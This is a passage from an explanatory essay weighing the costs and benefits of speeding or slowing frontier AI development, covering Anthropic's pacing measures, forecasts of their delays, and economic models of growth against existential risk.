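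He calls this a race to the top, and admits that it works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The forum commenter quoted earlier guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months. If that guess is right and there are five years left, the break-even test gives a rough estimate of how much Anthropic would have to have increased the world's safety research: 5–9% if λ is 1, or 11–19% if λ is 0.5. Based on the 2025 count of 1,100 people, that is about 60 to 210 people. A company of Anthropic's size could easily employ that many, but it is uncertain how many of them would have worked on safety somewhere else.

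Amodei would also count the safety work that Anthropic prompts other companies to do. In at least one clear case, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

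Zvi's main objection is that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think raising everyone to them is worth making everyone go faster. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still drive the race to the top. A company that only wanted to raise standards could therefore stay slightly behind the leader and speed up the field less.

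### The case for safety work that adds little capability

A funder could avoid this trade-off by paying only for research that makes AI safer without making it more powerful. In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues set out the general idea, which they called differential technology development. They argued that funders and governments should influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that add risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it exists before the virus escapes from a laboratory. For AI, this favours research such as detecting a model's hidden goals over research that makes the model a better assistant.

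Such money raises s and leaves Δ near zero, so nearly any amount passes the break-even test. It also doesn't require anyone to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive.

Valuable safety research may be inseparable from work that makes AI more useful. Christiano thinks it is hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems until someone has built basic solutions, which usually make AI more useful. He also thinks engineering experience shows researchers which ambitious ideas would work in practice. Safety researchers who avoided all work that makes AI more useful would lose most of these benefits. He compares avoiding such work to opposing improvements to the tax system so that people will dislike taxes more.

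His objection counts against a strict rule more than against the principle. A funder who can't find research with no effect on capability can still prefer projects that improve safety a lot and capability only a little. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that a funder could identify these projects by checking whether they improve safety scores by more than their gain in general capability would predict.

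### The case for slowing down

Amodei argued in his September essay that the companies have to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. Under his proposal, which did not ask for training to stop, companies would take enough time to align and protect each model, outside evaluators would confirm that they had, and governments would help coordinate the pace, first among democracies and then with China.

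Extra time has an advantage over extra staff because it isn't subject to the diminishing returns that λ measures. If two years remain, an extra year or two gives safety researchers 50–100% more time. With λ at 0.5, a funder would have to increase safety research staff by 125–300% to get the same result. Extra time also helps projects that nobody can speed up.

Employees of the leading companies had made a more limited request in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. It argues that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement asks for the ability to slow research, not for a pause. Some signatories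 had doubts about slowing down at all. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked response to a crisis.

Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei told readers that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Amodei suggests that legislation set this wait at 60–90 days.

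Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). All the figures are medians of wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

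In the same model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement, as it did during the pauses earlier in 2026. If dangerous capabilities are two years away, the delay gives safety researchers about 0.3% more time. Moving 100 people to safety work, which was announced with the delay, probably matters much more.

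Lifland estimates that the 60–90-day wait would add about 8% to a two-year period, generously assuming that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. He welcomes the wait but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car, because a slightly slower driver is still in danger.

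Slowing down is hardest to defend when only some developers do it. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, ABC News reports. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead, so it would need China's agreement or some way of slowing Chinese developers too. Neither government seemed keen in September. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

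If a careful developer slows down and a careless one catches up, dangerous AI may arrive only slightly later and under the careless developer's control. The break-even test doesn't account for this because it measures the total amount of safety research, regardless of who builds the first dangerous system. Lifland acknowledges the problem and says that if negotiations fail, the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing to China.

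### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI also harms people who die waiting for cures it could have brought sooner. Amodei makes this point forcefully, even though he wants to slow down. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could lead to cures for most major diseases within five to ten years.

Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of a world population of about 8 billion. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. A much smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts the people who would have been born later. But anyone who thinks the delay would leave the risk unchanged, or raise it by helping a careless rival, should reject even a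 short one.

The 20 million figure is invented, and the real number depends on how quickly discoveries become treatments. Running trials and building factories also takes time, so a one-year delay in AI might postpone a cure by less than a year. Lost benefits are therefore a strong reason to oppose a long delay that achieves nothing, but they count for much less if the delay would substantially reduce a risk of several per cent.

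### Pricing speed against catastrophe

Economists have modeled this choice, though mostly for science or technology as a whole. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a slowdown would change.

Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether a year of science is worthwhile if it also hastens a "time of perils", in which new technology raises everyone's annual risk of death. As a simplified version, suppose a year of science makes all later life 0.5% better, and the perils add a risk d each year once they begin. If pausing science for a year delays the perils by a year, it avoids one year of that risk. Science is then worthwhile only if d is below about 0.5%.

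Clancy also considers the possibility that the perils have already begun, or will begin whatever anyone does. In that case, a pause would forgo a year of better health and higher income without avoiding any danger. Science is therefore worth doing at any level of danger short of certain death, although it is worth less when people are less likely to live to enjoy it. Clancy gets a similar result if the dangerous science has been published but nobody has turned it into a technology yet.

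The result depends on whether a pause can still delay dangerous AI. If existing chips and published methods are already enough to build dangerous systems, spending less from now on would give up benefits and add little safety. If developers still need much larger computers and new ideas, spending less would delay those systems.

Charles Jones, whose growth model produced the time-shift formula, asks how rich AI would have to make people before they stopped accepting its risks. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a bachelor's thesis that builds on his work, explains that the answer turns on people's aversion to risk and the value they put on their lives. The reasoning is easy to follow in a small example. Suppose AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of its development. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached.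 It should stop when another year adds less to the value of life than it puts at risk:

10% × (value of a proportional rise in income) = 1% × (value of being alive)

Dividing both sides by the first value shows that society should stop when being alive is worth ten times as much as a doubling of income, with the doubling valued at income times its marginal value. If this ratio starts at 6, what happens next depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

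| Value of extra income | Best time to stop | Income by then | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1% rise is always worth the same | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Each 1% rise is worth half as much when income doubles | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

Both rows assume the same risk and growth, and differ only in how much rich people value becoming richer. If AI also cures diseases, cautious people should accept more risk than the second row suggests, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

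According to the same thesis, Jones later found that a society facing an existential risk of around 1% should spend about 2% of GDP on reducing it. For the United States, that would be about $630 billion a year, more than a thousand times the rough estimate of $550 million for safety staff. The recommendation assumes that money can reduce the risk. If safety research is limited by time or people rather than money, much of the extra spending would go to higher pay.

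### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up all technologies together can make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, even if it raises the yearly risk at first. Society spends less time at each dangerous stage. It also sooner becomes rich enough to give up some consumption for safety, so the risk may rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries, in a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

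Their argument depends on two kinds of risk. State risk comes from living with existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up as long as society stays at that stage. Transition risk comes from the experiments needed to develop new technology. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the two economists explain that doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk, unless the faster pace makes each experiment more dangerous.

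Suppose society has to pass through ten stages of technology. State risk is 0.5% a year, and each stage adds a transition risk of 0.5% at the normal speed. The totals below simply add up these risks, which is accurate enough when they are small.

| Speed | State risk | Total if speed doesn't affect experiments | Total if twice the speed makes each experiment twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
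| Normal | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Double | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

In the third column, faster is always safer. In the last column, going faster or slower than the best speed raises the risk. A speed of zero is never best if there is any state risk, because a small annual risk that lasts forever eventually leads to disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

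The AI boom fits these assumptions badly in one respect, because the 2024 paper is about an acceleration of all technologies, while more money and talent going into AI speeds up only one. If most of AI's danger is transition risk, and hurried companies make more mistakes, the last column is the better guide. One reason to expect hurry to be dangerous is that some safety research needs time. But someone who thinks the main threats are engineered diseases or nuclear war, and that AI would help prevent them, has reason to prefer the third column.

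The idea that wealth brings safety is also disputed. According to its *Summary*, David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* examines three arguments that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period that will end, including one based on the Kuznets curve, and finds none of them convincing. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the theory, objected that countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind their rivals, and may keep doing so however rich they become. AI companies and governments give much the same reason for not slowing down alone.
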